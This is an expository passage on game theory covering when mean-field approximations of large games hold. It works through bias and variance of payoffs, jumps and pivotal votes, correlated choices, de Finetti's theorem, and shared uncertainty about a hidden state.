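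The realised payoff varies much more. Its main source of variation is the middle term of the expansion, so when u′(q) is not zero, u(M) is approximately normal with variance

u′(q)²q(1 − q)/n.

Statisticians call this calculation the delta method. The typical fluctuation is therefore of order 1/√n, while the bias is of order 1/n.

For the earlier payoff 1 − p² with q = 0.4, the limit formula gives 0.84. Since u″ is −2, the bias is −0.24/n, which is exact because the Taylor expansion has no further terms. The slope at 0.4 is −0.8, so the variance is about 0.64 × 0.24/n, or 0.154/n. On the interval from 0 to 1, the slope reaches −2, so L = 2.

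| | 100 opponents | 1,000 opponents | 10,000 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of the expected payoff | −0.0024 | −0.00024 | −0.000024 |
| Standard deviation of the realised payoff | 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.0039 |
| Lipschitz bound on the average error | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.0098 |

Only the first row matters to a player who maximises expected payoff, and its values are negligible even with 100 opponents. The second row matters to a city planner who has to cope with whatever happens on a particular evening.

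The sign of the bias is often obvious without calculation. By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of a concave payoff such as 1 − p² is at most u(q) for any n, and that of a convex payoff is at least u(q). Only a linear payoff, like the one in the original game, is unbiased at every q.

If the mean of M differs from m, the formula for the bias needs another term, the difference multiplied by u′(m). For example, if the share includes the player's own decision to go out, its mean rises by about 0.6/n at q = 0.4. This lowers the payoff 1 − p² by about 0.48/n, twice the effect of the curvature. An analyst who corrects for one of these effects in a small game should also correct for the other.

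Such corrections can make the approximation usable with few players. If the payoff is 1 − p³ and q = 0.4, the limit formula gives 0.936. With ten opponents, the bias formula subtracts 0.0288 to give 0.9072, close to the exact expected payoff of 0.9067. Researchers who study large random systems, such as networks of queues, call the corrected version a refined mean-field approximation. *Bias and Refinement of Multiscale Mean Field Models* (2022) derives one that reduces the bias from order 1/n to order 1/n², and finds it almost exact in an example with about ten components. *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) obtains the same improvement for components that are not identical.

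The rates change if the slope of u at q is zero, because the squared term then dominates. For example, a player who likes a moderate crowd and receives 1 − (p − 0.4)² gets 1 − 0.24/n on average when q = 0.4. The fluctuations are also of order 1/n, and they are lopsided because the payoff can fall below 1 but never exceed it.

If u has a kink at q, the misses no longer cancel. Suppose crowding does no harm until 40 percent are out, so the payoff is 1 for p up to 0.4 and 1 − (p − 0.4) beyond it. At q = 0.4, only the misses above 0.4 reduce the payoff, by about 0.195/√n on average. With 100 opponents the reduction is 0.02, eight times the bias of 1 − p². Such kinks appear wherever a road or hospital has spare capacity up to some load, and players' choices often push the load towards that point.

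### Payoffs without a bound

A continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded, so the boundedness condition matters mainly when the aggregate has no upper limit, as with average wealth, or when the payoff changes with n. Without a bound, very rare events can dominate the expected payoff.

Suppose each of n opponents independently has a 1/n² chance of causing an accident that lowers every player's payoff by n. The chance of any accident is at most 1/n, so as n grows, the realised payoff from going out converges in probability to the mean-field value of 0.6. But the expected number of accidents is 1/n and each lowers the payoff by n, so the expected payoff is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for every n and does not converge to the mean-field value.

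Uniform integrability excludes such cases. It requires that payoffs larger than K in absolute value contribute almost nothing to the mean when K is large, and that the same K works for every n. If payoffs converge in probability, the average error goes to zero exactly when this condition holds. A simple way to verify it is to show that the mean squared payoff stays below some constant C for all n, since payoffs larger than K in absolute value then contribute at most C/K. In the accident example, the mean squared payoff grows like n.

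An unbounded payoff may still pass the check. If everyone who goes out shares a prize of n + 1 equally, a player who finds k others out receives (n + 1)/(k + 1). The largest possible payoff grows with n, but the mean square never exceeds 12.5 when q = 0.4. The expected payoff is then (1 − 0.6^(n+1))/0.4, which is 2.491 with ten opponents and approaches 2.5 as n grows. If the payoff is instead 1/M, which leaves the player out of the count, it is infinite when nobody else is out. With 1,000 opponents this has a probability of about 10⁻²²², but it still makes the expected payoff infinite.

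Growth in a payoff that is linear or slower does not prevent the payoff from converging, as long as the variance of the aggregate goes to zero. Cui and Pillichshammer show this for aggregates that can take any positive value. If the number of people out is Poisson with mean 0.4n, the payoff 1 − M has no lower bound, but its average error is at most √(0.4/n), or 0.02 for n = 1,000.

### Payoffs that jump

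Suppose a player wins a prize of 1 if the share of others who are out is below 0.4, and nothing otherwise. If everyone goes out independently with probability 0.4, the share converges to 0.4, where the formula gives a payoff of 0. But the expected prize is 0.38 with ten opponents, 0.46 with 100 and 0.496 with 10,000, and it tends to 1/2 because the share is below 0.4 about half the time in large games. The realised prize is always 0 or 1, and in the limit each is equally likely. Changing the prize at exactly 0.4 would not make the realised payoff converge.

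A jump in u away from m does not prevent convergence, because the continuity argument only uses u near m. Kalai (2001), in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, similarly notes that his results assume continuity everywhere but need it only near expected play. Convergence can still be slow if the jump is close to m. If everyone goes out with probability 0.39, the chance of winning the prize tends to 1 as the number of opponents grows, but it is 0.54 with 100 opponents, 0.73 with 1,000 and 0.98 with 10,000.

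The usable formula near a threshold comes from the central limit theorem. The chance that M falls below a threshold τ is approximately

Φ((τ − q)√n / √(q(1 − q))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The Berry–Esseen inequality turns this into a guarantee for finite n. It bounds the error at every threshold by Cβ/√n, where β is the average cubed absolute deviation of one choice from its mean, measured in standard deviations, and C is a constant. For a choice with probability 0.4, β is 1.06. *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (2018) describes a method that, given enough computing power, brings the bound on C for yes-or-no choices as close as desired to about 0.41, the lowest possible value.

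For q = 0.4 the error is therefore at most about 0.435/√n, or 0.0435 with 100 opponents. This bound is almost exact. If the prize also goes to players who find exactly 40 percent out, the chance of winning is 0.543, which is 0.043 away from the normal value of 1/2. Multiplying the bound by the size of the jump gives a bound on the error in the expected payoff. Hoeffding's inequality is little use here because it limits how far the share is likely to be from q, but not how often it lands on each side.

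Equilibrium can put the limiting share exactly on a threshold. Suppose going out pays 1 if fewer than 40 percent of the others are out and 0 otherwise, while staying home always pays 0.6. In the limit, everyone wants to go out if the share is below 0.4 and stay home if it is 0.4 or more, so there is no mean-field equilibrium. The game with n players has a symmetric equilibrium in which each player goes out with probability about 0.4 − 0.124/√n, so that the chance of finding fewer than 40 percent of the others out is 0.6. As n grows, the probability of going out approaches 0.4, but the expected payoff from going out stays at 0.6, even though the actual payoff is always 0 or 1.

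Peña and colleagues point to many collective action problems in which a group needs a minimum number of contributors and one person's decision can change everyone's payoff. They note that averaging over the other players' actions is inappropriate for these problems in groups of moderate size.

### Pivotal votes

Majority voting is the standard hard case because the quantity of interest is the effect of one player at the jump. Suppose n + 1 people vote in a referendum, with n even. A voter changes the result only if the others split evenly. If each of them votes yes with probability 1/2, independently, Stirling's approximation for factorials gives the chance of a tie as about

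√(2/(πn)).

*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) derives the chance that one vote decides a yes-or-no ballot when all the other voters choose independently and are equally likely to vote either way. It attributes the argument to Lionel Penrose. The chance is 0.08 with 100 other voters, 0.0008 with a million, and zero in the mean-field limit.

An error of 0.0008 times the value of the result can determine whether voting is worthwhile, though it would be negligible for most purposes. Suppose getting the preferred result is worth 1,000 times the cost of voting. The expected gain from voting is then about 2.5 times the cost with 100,000 other voters, but only 0.8 times with a million. In the limit, the representative player has no influence on the result and so never votes, however much is at stake.

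The probability of a tie is also harder to approximate than the probability that yes wins. It equals the probability that at most half vote yes minus the probability that fewer than half do. The normal approximation gives the same value for both, and the Berry–Esseen inequality bounds the error in each by 0.4/√n. This shows only that the probability of a tie is between 0 and 0.8/√n. The true value is at the top of that range, but proving this requires calculating individual probabilities, for example with Stirling's formula.

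The chance of a tie is also extremely sensitive to q. If each of the million others votes yes with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, it falls from 0.0008 to about 10⁻⁹⁰. No poll could measure q accurately enough to reliably distinguish these cases. The square-root rule also requires independent votes, as *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) stresses.

*On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) considers voters who know their true chance of being pivotal and vote only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Turnout in large elections should then be negligible, but it is not. The paper still assumes that voters maximise expected utility but allows them to misjudge their chance of being pivotal. A mean-field model of turnout needs an assumption like this, or a direct benefit from voting, because the instrumental benefit disappears in the limit.

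### The influence of one player

Checking slopes and jumps works when the payoff is a function of a known aggregate. A more general test uses the Lipschitz constant of a game, δ, which Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, define as the largest change in any player's payoff that a single opponent can cause by switching actions. In the going-out game with n opponents, δ is 1/n. More generally, Gradwohl and Kalai show that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the slope of the payoff function is bounded. If one more person going out can change somebody's payoff by 1/4, δ is at least 1/4 however many players there are.

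When n opponents choose independently, a player's payoff from a given action differs from its expected value by r or more with probability at most

2 exp(−r²/(2nδ²)).

We can see why by learning the opponents' choices one at a time and updating the expected payoff after each. Each update is at most δ in size and averages zero given the earlier choices. The updates mostly cancel, so n of them typically add up to no more than δ√n. For δ = 1/n and 1,000 opponents, the chance that the payoff differs from its initial expected value by 0.1 or more is at most 0.013.

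The bound applies even when the game is not anonymous. Azrieli and Shmaya give the example of a network in which each player's payoff depends on their neighbours' choices. If a player has d neighbours and each can change the payoff by 1/d, only those d opponents contribute updates, and the payoff concentrates when d is large. However, it concentrates around its own expected value, which may differ from the payoff at the population-wide share. For example, a player whose neighbours are unusually sociable will predictably face a larger crowd than average.

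If δ is much smaller than 1/n, even all the opponents together can hardly change a player's payoff, so each player has an almost separate decision problem. If δ is of order 1/n, the opponents together affect the payoff but their random variation averages out, which is the usual mean-field case. If δ is of order 1/√n, the bound no longer tightens as n grows, and the variation may not average out.

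A large δ suggests that the approximation may fail but doesn't prove it, because δ measures the worst case. For example, the prize for keeping the share of players who go out below 0.4 gives δ = 1 for every n, even if each player goes out with probability 0.2 and the share is almost never near 0.4.

### Payoffs scaled by √n

Random variation does not vanish as n grows when payoffs depend on S = √n(M − q). For q = 0.4, the distribution of S approaches a normal distribution with variance 0.24. If going out pays 1 − S², the expected payoff is 0.76 for every n, but substituting M = 0.4 into the formula gives 1. The bias formula gives this difference because the payoff's second derivative with respect to M is −2n, which cancels the n in the denominator.

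The continuity argument fails here even though the payoff is continuous in the share for each n. The distance δ within which the payoff stays close to its limiting value shrinks like 1/√n, as fast as the typical error in the share. When the payoff function changes with n, the argument works only if the same δ can be used for all n, a condition called equicontinuity.

This kind of scaling arises when a planner sets capacity close to expected demand. Suppose a venue expects 40 percent of n people to come and adds a safety margin of 0.5√n seats. With 10,000 people, that means 4,050 seats, and the venue is too small about 15 percent of the time. With a million people, the margin is 500 seats and the chance of overcrowding is still about 15 percent. If the margin were a fixed percentage of n, overcrowding would become increasingly unlikely as n grew, toward a probability of zero, and the mean-field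 formula would be safe to use for large n.

Azrieli and Shmaya build another example from many simultaneous games of matching pennies, which they describe as a square array of lights with one player for each row and each column. Each player has a switch that flips every light in their line. Row players want their lights on, and column players want theirs off. A player's payoff is the difference between the numbers of lights on and off in their line, multiplied by about 1/√n and cut off at −1 and 1. For any large even number of players, there is an initial pattern of lights for which at least one player can always gain more than 1/3 by changing strategy, whatever pure strategies everyone chooses. Each player's influence goes to zero as the number of players grows, but too slowly for the others' choices to average out.

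### One expert whom everyone wants to match

At the other extreme, a single player's influence may not shrink at all. In Kalai's example, each player chooses computer I or computer M. Player 1 is an expert who is equally likely to prefer either computer and receives 1 for choosing the preferred one. Every other player receives 1 for matching the expert's choice and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, the expert chooses the preferred computer and the others each toss a fair coin.

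The choices are independent, and the share choosing I settles at 1/2. Each follower expects a payoff of 1/2 but receives either 0 or 1, whether there are two followers or a million. About half of them would want to change computers after seeing the expert's choice. The Lipschitz constant stays at 1 because the expert can change any follower's payoff from 0 to 1. Adding followers only averages out choices that don't affect anyone else's payoff. Gradwohl and Kalai make the same point more generally, noting that adding dummy players to a small game does not make it a large one.

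The example is a difficult case because its payoffs can be written as a function of an aggregate, but not a continuous one. Kalai treats "expert who prefers I", "expert who prefers M" and "non-expert" as types, and lets payoffs depend on the share of players with each combination of type and action. A follower can then tell what the expert chose by which expert combination has a positive share. But that share represents a single player, so it goes to zero as the population grows. As Kalai explains in *Large Robust Games*, there are populations arbitrarily close to one with no experts in which a follower receives 1, and others just as close in which the same follower receives 0.

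An analyst can fix the approximation by keeping the share and the expert's choice as separate variables. The limit then has two cases, one for each computer the expert might choose, and in each case a follower's own choice determines their payoff.

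## Measuring shared uncertainty and its effect on payoffs

In the last example, every follower's payoff depended on one expert's choice, and adding followers did not average it out. An unknown such as the weather can have a similar effect by moving many players' choices in the same direction. This kind of uncertainty is shared, whereas idiosyncratic uncertainty, such as a private coin toss or an individual taste, affects each player separately. Only idiosyncratic uncertainty averages out as the number of players grows. The correlation between two players' choices measures how much of the uncertainty they share, and it limits how steady the aggregate can become.

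### The correlation floor

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be quantities with the same variance σ², and suppose every pair has correlation ρ, so that its covariance is ρσ². The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances and, counting each pair in both orders, n(n − 1) covariances, so the sum has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

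If ρ is zero, the variance is σ²/n, the formula for independent players. If ρ is positive, the variance falls as n grows but never goes below ρσ².

Setting this variance equal to σ²/N and solving for N gives the effective number of players,

N = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which rises with n but never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation | 100 players | 10,000 players | 1,000,000 players | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
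| 0.001 | 91 | 909 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/6 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |

A correlation too small to notice between two players can still have a large effect on the share of players who go out. If everyone goes out with probability 0.4 and ρ is 0.01, learning that one player is out raises the probability that another is out from 0.4 to only 0.406. Yet however many players there are, the standard deviation of the share never falls below 0.049, its value for 100 independent players. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem in combining several estimates of one quantity. They found that estimates with positively correlated errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on their combined precision tend to be very low.

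If the correlation differs between pairs, the average covariance replaces ρσ², and the share settles near its mean exactly when that average goes to zero. For the earlier 4,000 people in households of four, the average correlation is 3/3,999, which again gives 1,000 effective players. Suppose each of the celebrity's followers copies the celebrity with probability 0.3 and otherwise decides independently, and is equally likely to go out in either case. Any two followers then have a correlation of 0.3², or 0.09, so the share among a million followers varies about as much as it would among 11 independent players.

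Negative correlation between players' choices makes the share who go out vary less, but this correlation must approach zero as the population grows. The share's variance cannot be negative, so ρ is at least −1/(n − 1). The original game has an equilibrium that reaches this limit, in which a random draw determines which 41 of the 101 players go out. Any two players' choices then have a correlation of −0.01, and the share who go out does not vary.

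### Weather that everyone can see

Suppose fine and wet days are equally likely, staying home pays 0.4 on fine days and 0.8 on wet days, and everyone sees the weather before deciding. In the symmetric equilibrium, players still go out with probability 1 − h, which is 0.6 on fine days and 0.2 on wet days, and they randomise independently given the weather. As the number of opponents n grows, the share M of them who go out tends to 0.6 on fine days and 0.2 on wet days. The payoff from going out therefore tends to 0.4 on fine days and 0.8 on wet days, rather than to its average of 0.6, as in the earlier weather example.

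In weather s, each player goes out with probability q(s). Two players' choices are correlated only because both respond to s, so their covariance is the variance of q(s). Both values of q(s) lie 0.2 away from their mean of 0.4, so this variance is 0.04. Over all days, a player goes out with probability 0.4, so the variance of one choice is 0.24. The correlation is therefore ρ = 0.04/0.24 = 1/6. The variance of M is 0.04 + 0.20/n, so however large the crowd, it never falls below 0.04, the variance that six independent players would give.

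| | 10 opponents | 100 opponents | 1,000 opponents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the share over all days | 0.245 | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Typical distance of the share from q(s) | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Effective number of players | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6 |

The comparison with six players applies only to the variance. If six people each go out independently with probability 0.4, two or three of them are out 59% of the time, which puts the share fairly near 0.4. With 100 opponents who respond to the weather, the share is within 0.05 of 0.4 only about one day in a thousand. A normal distribution with the right mean and variance would therefore describe the share poorly, because it would peak at 0.4, where the share almost never falls.

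An analyst can estimate the effective number from many days of records by dividing q̄(1 − q̄) by the variance of the daily share of players who are out, where q̄ is the average share. If 40 percent of 1,000 players are out on average and the daily share has a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective number is 0.24/0.0025, or 96. An analyst cannot estimate the correlation from one day's data, however many players there are, because the players' choices are independent once the weather is fixed.

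The records should also count days rather than outings. Three quarters of all outings happen on fine days, when going out pays 0.4, so a survey of people who are out would give an average payoff of 0.5, below the average over days of 0.6.

How much of the uncertainty is shared depends on which players make up the aggregate. If a country has 100 equally large towns with independent weather, only about one pair of people in a hundred lives in the same town, so the average correlation is about 1/600. The effective number of players for the national share is then at most about 600. For players who care only about the crowd in their own town, the effective number is still at most six.

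### The Jensen gap

The payoff from going out is linear in the share, so using the average share of 0.4 still gives the right expected payoff. This is not true of curved payoffs. Suppose a resident beside the park makes no decision and receives 1 − p² when a share p of the players are out. The example uses a bystander because players with this payoff would also change how often they go out, which would mix two effects. With a large crowd, the resident gets 0.64 on fine days and 0.96 on wet ones, or 0.80 on average. Using the average share gives 0.84.

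The difference is another case of Jensen's inequality for concave payoffs. Raising the share from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the resident's payoff by 0.20, while reducing the share from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the payoff by only 0.12.

When n people choose whether to go out, the resident's expected payoff is 0.80 − 0.20/n. The last term is the bias from idiosyncratic variation, and it shrinks to zero as n grows. The change from 0.84 to 0.80 remains. For a smooth payoff u, this change is approximately ½u″(q̄) times the variance of q(s), provided the values of q(s) are close together across states. Averaging u(q(s)) over the states is just as easy and gives the exact limit.

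Averaging over the states also works for some payoffs that jump. With the earlier prize of 1 for a share below 0.4, the approximation failed when the share settled at the threshold. In the weather game, the share is near 0.2 on wet days, when players win the prize, and near 0.6 on fine days, when they miss it. Both values are well away from the threshold, so with 100 opponents there are exceptions on fewer than one day in 10,000. The expected prize converges to 1/2.

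### What fails and what still converges

Convergence to a constant fails. In the weather game, the probability that M is more than 0.1 away from 0.4 tends to one. But two weaker results hold whenever players choose independently given a shared state s:

- in each state, M converges to q(s), and a payoff u(M) converges to u(q(s)) if u is continuous at q(s);
- if u is also bounded, the expected payoff converges to the average of u(q(s)) over the states, weighted by their probabilities.

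Both follow from applying the earlier checks to one state at a time. For instance, Hoeffding's bound holds in every state, so it also limits the distance between M and its random target q(s). The aggregate therefore converges to a random limit. In games played over time, shared shocks keep arriving, so *Mean field games with common noise* (2014) replaces the aggregate's fixed path with a random one.

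Sometimes the aggregate has no limit of any kind. Kalai and Shmaya (2013), in *Compressed Equilibrium in Large Repeated Games of Incomplete Information*, give the example of drivers who all keep right when their number is even and all keep left when it is odd. Both patterns are equilibria, and the outcome is certain for any given number of drivers. But the share on the right alternates between 1 and 0 as drivers join, and there is no shared state to condition on. They exclude such cases by considering only strategies that do not depend on the number of players. If a game has several equilibria and players do not always coordinate on the same one, the limit can also be random, even without a shared unknown in the payoffs.

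In other games, the aggregate varies with the shared state even in the limit, but the relevant payoff does not. The gain from going out instead of staying home is 1 − M − h. In the weather game, M tends to 1 − h, so this gain tends to zero in both kinds of weather, even though the payoffs from both actions vary. Its typical size is √(0.20/n). Similarly, if everyone who goes out picks one of two parks at random, each park's share of the visitors tends to 1/2 whatever the weather. An analyst should therefore compare the limits of the relevant payoff across states, as well as those of the aggregate. If the payoff has the same limit in every state, shared uncertainty does not prevent it from converging.

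### Exchangeable players

The weather is a shared state that an analyst can name and observe. Often the analyst suspects that something influences all the players but cannot list the possibilities. Bruno de Finetti proved that a description in terms of a shared state exists whenever the players are symmetric.

Random quantities are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when the players' names are permuted. For example, the probability that Ann and Bob go out while Carol stays home must be the same for any other three people in those roles. Exchangeable choices need not be independent. In the weather game, the players' choices are exchangeable, but two given players both go out with probability 0.20, compared with 0.16 if their choices were independent.

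Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, review the theorem, which dates from the 1930s. Suppose X₁, X₂, … is an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every list of values x₁, …, xₙ containing k ones,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p).

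This is the distribution that results if chance first picks p according to μ and each player then goes out independently with probability p. The share who are out tends to p, so μ is the distribution of the limiting share. In the weather game, μ puts probability 1/2 on 0.2 and 1/2 on 0.6.

In an infinite exchangeable population, the covariance between two players' choices equals the variance of p. The share therefore converges to a constant exactly when the correlation is zero, in which case the choices are fully independent. Without exchangeability, zero correlation does not guarantee that choices are independent, as in the earlier example of players who followed ten coins.

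The theorem can fail for finite groups. Suppose exactly one of two players goes out, and each is equally likely to do so. Their choices are exchangeable. But if p were drawn at random and each player then independently went out with probability p, the average of p² would have to be zero because the players are never both out, and the average of (1 − p)² would have to be zero because they are never both home. The first condition requires p = 0 and the second requires p = 1, so no distribution of p satisfies both. Gavalakis and colleagues credit the example to Persi Diaconis.

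De Finetti's theorem nearly holds for small groups taken from a large exchangeable population. Given the total number of players out, every arrangement is equally likely, so looking at k of the n players is like drawing k balls from an urn without replacement. Drawing with replacement would make the choices independent, and the two methods hardly differ when k is much smaller than n. Diaconis and David Freedman used this comparison in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). For yes-or-no choices, their result implies that the probability of any event involving k of the players is within 2k/n of its value under some mixture of the kind in the theorem. For ten players out of 1,000, the error is at most 0.02.

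The bound gives no useful information about the whole population, where k equals n. If exactly 41 of 101 players always go out, then in the natural mixture each player goes out independently with probability 41/101. This mixture describes a few players well, but it gives the overall share a standard deviation of 0.049, although the true share never varies.

### Macro and micro uncertainty

Applying this result to games requires a version for players' types, meaning their tastes and private information, because players choose their actions after learning their own type. *Incomplete-information games in large populations with anonymity* (Hellwig, 2022) provides one for a continuum of players. Each player's payoff may depend on their type and action, the distribution of everyone's actions, and an unknown that affects everybody.

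Hellwig assumes that types are exchangeable in pairs, apart from a negligible set of players. He shows that the uncertainty then splits into a macro part, which is the distribution of types in the population, and a micro part, which is which player has which type. Given the distribution, types are independent between almost all pairs of players, and the probability that a player has a particular type equals the share of the population with that type. This is a conditional law of large numbers. For example, if an unknown share f of the population dislikes going out, the uncertainty about f is macro uncertainty. Once f is known, each player has probability f of disliking it, and this remaining uncertainty averages out.

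Exchangeability does not limit the size of the macro part. Hellwig proves that any probability distribution over population distributions can occur in an exchangeable model, so treating the players symmetrically does not guarantee that the aggregate will converge to a constant.

An analyst usually assumes the split in the prior distribution, but players act on their beliefs after learning their types. Hellwig also shows that exchangeability in a common prior is equivalent to exchangeability in the beliefs of almost every player. A player can therefore ignore opponents' identities and form beliefs only about the distribution of types and any other shared unknown. These beliefs, together with the strategies in use, determine what the player expects of the aggregate.

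If a continuum of players is represented by points on an interval and their types are independent, the function from players to types is almost surely too irregular for the share of players with a given type to be defined. Hellwig follows a solution by Yeneng Sun, who enlarges the family of sets whose size can be measured. Hammond and Sun (2003), in *Monte Carlo simulation of macroeconomic risk with a continuum of agents*, instead take larger and larger finite samples of players. They show that the sample averages converge almost surely when the random variables are exchangeable in pairs, and that individual shocks are independent given the macroeconomic risk. Their approach is closer to the question of how a finite game behaves as the number of players grows.

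### Keeping the state in the equilibrium

The mean-field limit can still describe a one-shot game with a shared state if each state s has its own aggregate m(s). For a mean-field equilibrium, the optimality condition is then that the strategy maximises a player's expected payoff given what the player knows about the state, with m(s) as the aggregate in state s. The consistency condition is that the strategy produces m(s) in every state when everyone uses it.

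The representative player still has no influence on the aggregate, but now must decide under uncertainty. *Large strategic dynamic interactions* (2018) likewise notes that the law of large numbers cannot remove uncertainty about a single shared state, so the limit has to be a Bayesian game, in which players hold probabilistic beliefs about that state.

Kalai and Shmaya illustrate the calculation with donors to a charity. One donor wants to give more than most people but not be the most generous. The donor's payoff from giving x dollars is 1 − (F(x) − 0.9)², where F(x) is the share of the others who give x or less. If the donor knows how likely each of the others is to give each amount, the donor can replace the random F with its expected value and choose the amount at which it reaches 0.9. If the others' behaviour depends on an unknown state, the donor should replace F with its expected value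 in each state separately and then average the payoffs across states.

Averaging the distributions first can lead to a different choice. Suppose the other gifts are equally likely to be spread evenly from $1 to $100 or from $1 to $200. The pooled distribution has its 0.9 point at $160, where the expected payoff is 0.990. The best gift is $180, with an expected payoff of 0.995. If the other gifts only go up to $100, $160 and $180 both exceed all of them and earn the same payoff, so the donor should aim for the 0.9 point of the $1 to $200 range.

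Kalai and Shmaya also show that, in a game played once by n players, the expected payoff this method gives differs from the true one by at most C√(log n/n), where C depends on the number of types and actions and on how sharply outcomes respond to the aggregate, but not on n. The bound holds when types are independent given the state and small changes in the aggregate have proportionately small effects on the probabilities of outcomes.

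### What the players know about the state

In the weather game, everyone sees the state, so there is a separate equilibrium for each kind of weather. Now suppose nobody has any information about the weather before deciding. The average payoff from staying home is 0.6, and everyone goes out with probability 0.4. Their choices are independent, so M converges to 0.4. The weather is still a shared unknown, but it affects only the payoff from staying home, not the aggregate. On wet days, the players who went out will still wish they had stayed home, no matter how many of them there are.

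An unseen state can also change how crowding affects payoffs. Suppose staying home always pays 0.6 and going out pays 1 − M/c, where c is the park's capacity and is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. The average of 1/c is 1.5, so players are indifferent when 1 − 1.5M = 0.6, which makes M, the share going out, about 0.267. Replacing the unknown capacity with its average of 0.75 would give 0.3, which is the wrong equilibrium even though M converges to a constant.

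Private signals lie between full information and none. Suppose each player receives a separate forecast that is correct with probability r, independently of the other forecasts once the weather is fixed. If players go out with probability a after a forecast of fine weather and b after a forecast of rain, the shares out are

m(fine) = ra + (1 − r)b and m(wet) = (1 − r)a + rb.

After a fine forecast, the expected gain from going out is r(0.6 − m(fine)) + (1 − r)(0.2 − m(wet)). After a wet forecast, r and 1 − r swap places. Unless r is 1/2, both gains can be zero only if the share going out is 0.6 in fine weather and 0.2 in wet weather, as it is when everyone sees the weather. Players can produce these shares if r is at least 0.75. At r = 0.75, they go out with probability 0.8 after a fine forecast and never after a wet one. Below 0.75, they still stay home after a wet forecast and go out with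 probability (0.2 + 0.4r)/(r² + (1 − r)²) after a fine one.

| Accuracy of the forecasts | Share out on fine days | Share out on wet days | Limit on effective number | Resident's expected payoff with a large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 0.40 | 0.40 | none | 0.840 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 34 | 0.814 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 8.9 | 0.801 |
| 0.75 or more | 0.60 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.800 |

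Better information makes the aggregate harder to predict for someone who does not know the weather. Forecasts that are wrong a quarter of the time already have the full effect, because their errors are idiosyncratic and average out across the crowd.

A forecast that everyone hears works differently because its errors are shared. If one public forecast is right 75% of the time, the average payoff from staying home is 0.5 after a fine forecast and 0.7 after a wet one, so the share of players who go out is 0.5 after a fine forecast and 0.3 after a wet one. These shares depend on the forecast, not the actual weather, so the shared state in the equilibrium has to include both the forecast and the weather.

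Players' own tastes can also act as signals. Kalai and Shmaya describe a game in which people choose red or blue hats. A hidden state, red or blue with equal chance, determines whether 60% of the players prefer red or 60% prefer blue. Everyone gets 0.05 for wearing their preferred colour. In addition, 90% of players receive the share of people whose colour they match, and the other 10% receive the share they do not match. Kalai and Shmaya propose an equilibrium in which everybody starts with their preferred colour, and they justify it by giving both states probability 1/2. But a player who prefers red should believe that the state is red with probability 0.6, and so expect 52% of hats to be red. If that player wants to be different, red is worth 0.53 and blue 0.52. The equilibrium still holds because red is better by 0.01, but it would fail if the preferred colour were worth less than 0.04.

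Hellwig uses bank runs to show two ways such signals can matter. In some models, depositors know only their own need for cash, and other people's needs matter because they affect how many will withdraw. In other models, each depositor receives a noisy signal about the quality of the bank's assets, so other depositors' signals also carry information about what the depositor's own money is worth. In both cases a depositor needs beliefs only about shared quantities, which are the distribution of signals and, in the second case, the quality of the assets. Hellwig warns that some ways of assigning such beliefs to types are incompatible with a common prior. Specifying the probability of each signal in each state, as in the forecast example, avoids this problem.

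He leaves open when equilibria of this kind exist. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) gives the first existence result for large games with a continuum of both players and states. It uses methods for supermodular games, in which an action becomes more attractive as others do more of it, as in a bank run. The going-out game has the opposite property, but its equilibria are easy to calculate directly.

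An analyst who does not know what information the players have can use Bayes correlated equilibria to work out which outcomes are possible. In such an equilibrium, a mediator who may know the state privately recommends an action to each player, and every player is willing to follow the recommendation. *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games* (2021) recalls a result by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris that these equilibria cover the outcomes of ordinary Bayesian equilibria under every possible information structure. The paper then shows that limits of Bayes correlated equilibria in finite games are Bayes correlated equilibria of the limit game.

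This guarantees the resident beside the park a minimum expected payoff in the limit. Suppose the mediator recommends going out to a share m of the players, where m may depend on the weather and on chance. Those players gain 1 − m − h by obeying, so the average of m(1 − m − h) is at least 0. The average of m² is therefore at most the average of m(1 − h). Since m(1 − h) is at most half of m² + (1 − h)², the average of m² is at most that of (1 − h)², which is 0.20. The resident's expected payoff in the limit is therefore at least 0.80, whatever the players know about the weather.

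## Checking whether a player would gain by deviating

An analyst who recommends a strategy needs to know how much one player could gain by abandoning it while everyone else follows it. If payoffs converge and the strategy is optimal in the mean-field limit, that gain is small, at least on average. A stricter test is whether players are still satisfied with their choices after seeing what the others did. Shared uncertainty can make a strategy fail this test.

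### From the limit to the finite game

Suppose n players all use a mean-field equilibrium strategy σ that produces the aggregate m. Let U(a) be a player's expected payoff from taking action a while the others follow σ, and let U(σ) be the player's expected payoff from following σ too. The proof that σ is an ε-equilibrium has three steps.

1. Bound the deviator's own effect. In a one-shot game the opponents choose without seeing the deviation, so their choices stay the same. An aggregate that covers only the opponents doesn't change at all. One that includes the deviator changes by at most 1/n, which changes a payoff with Lipschitz constant L by at most L/n.
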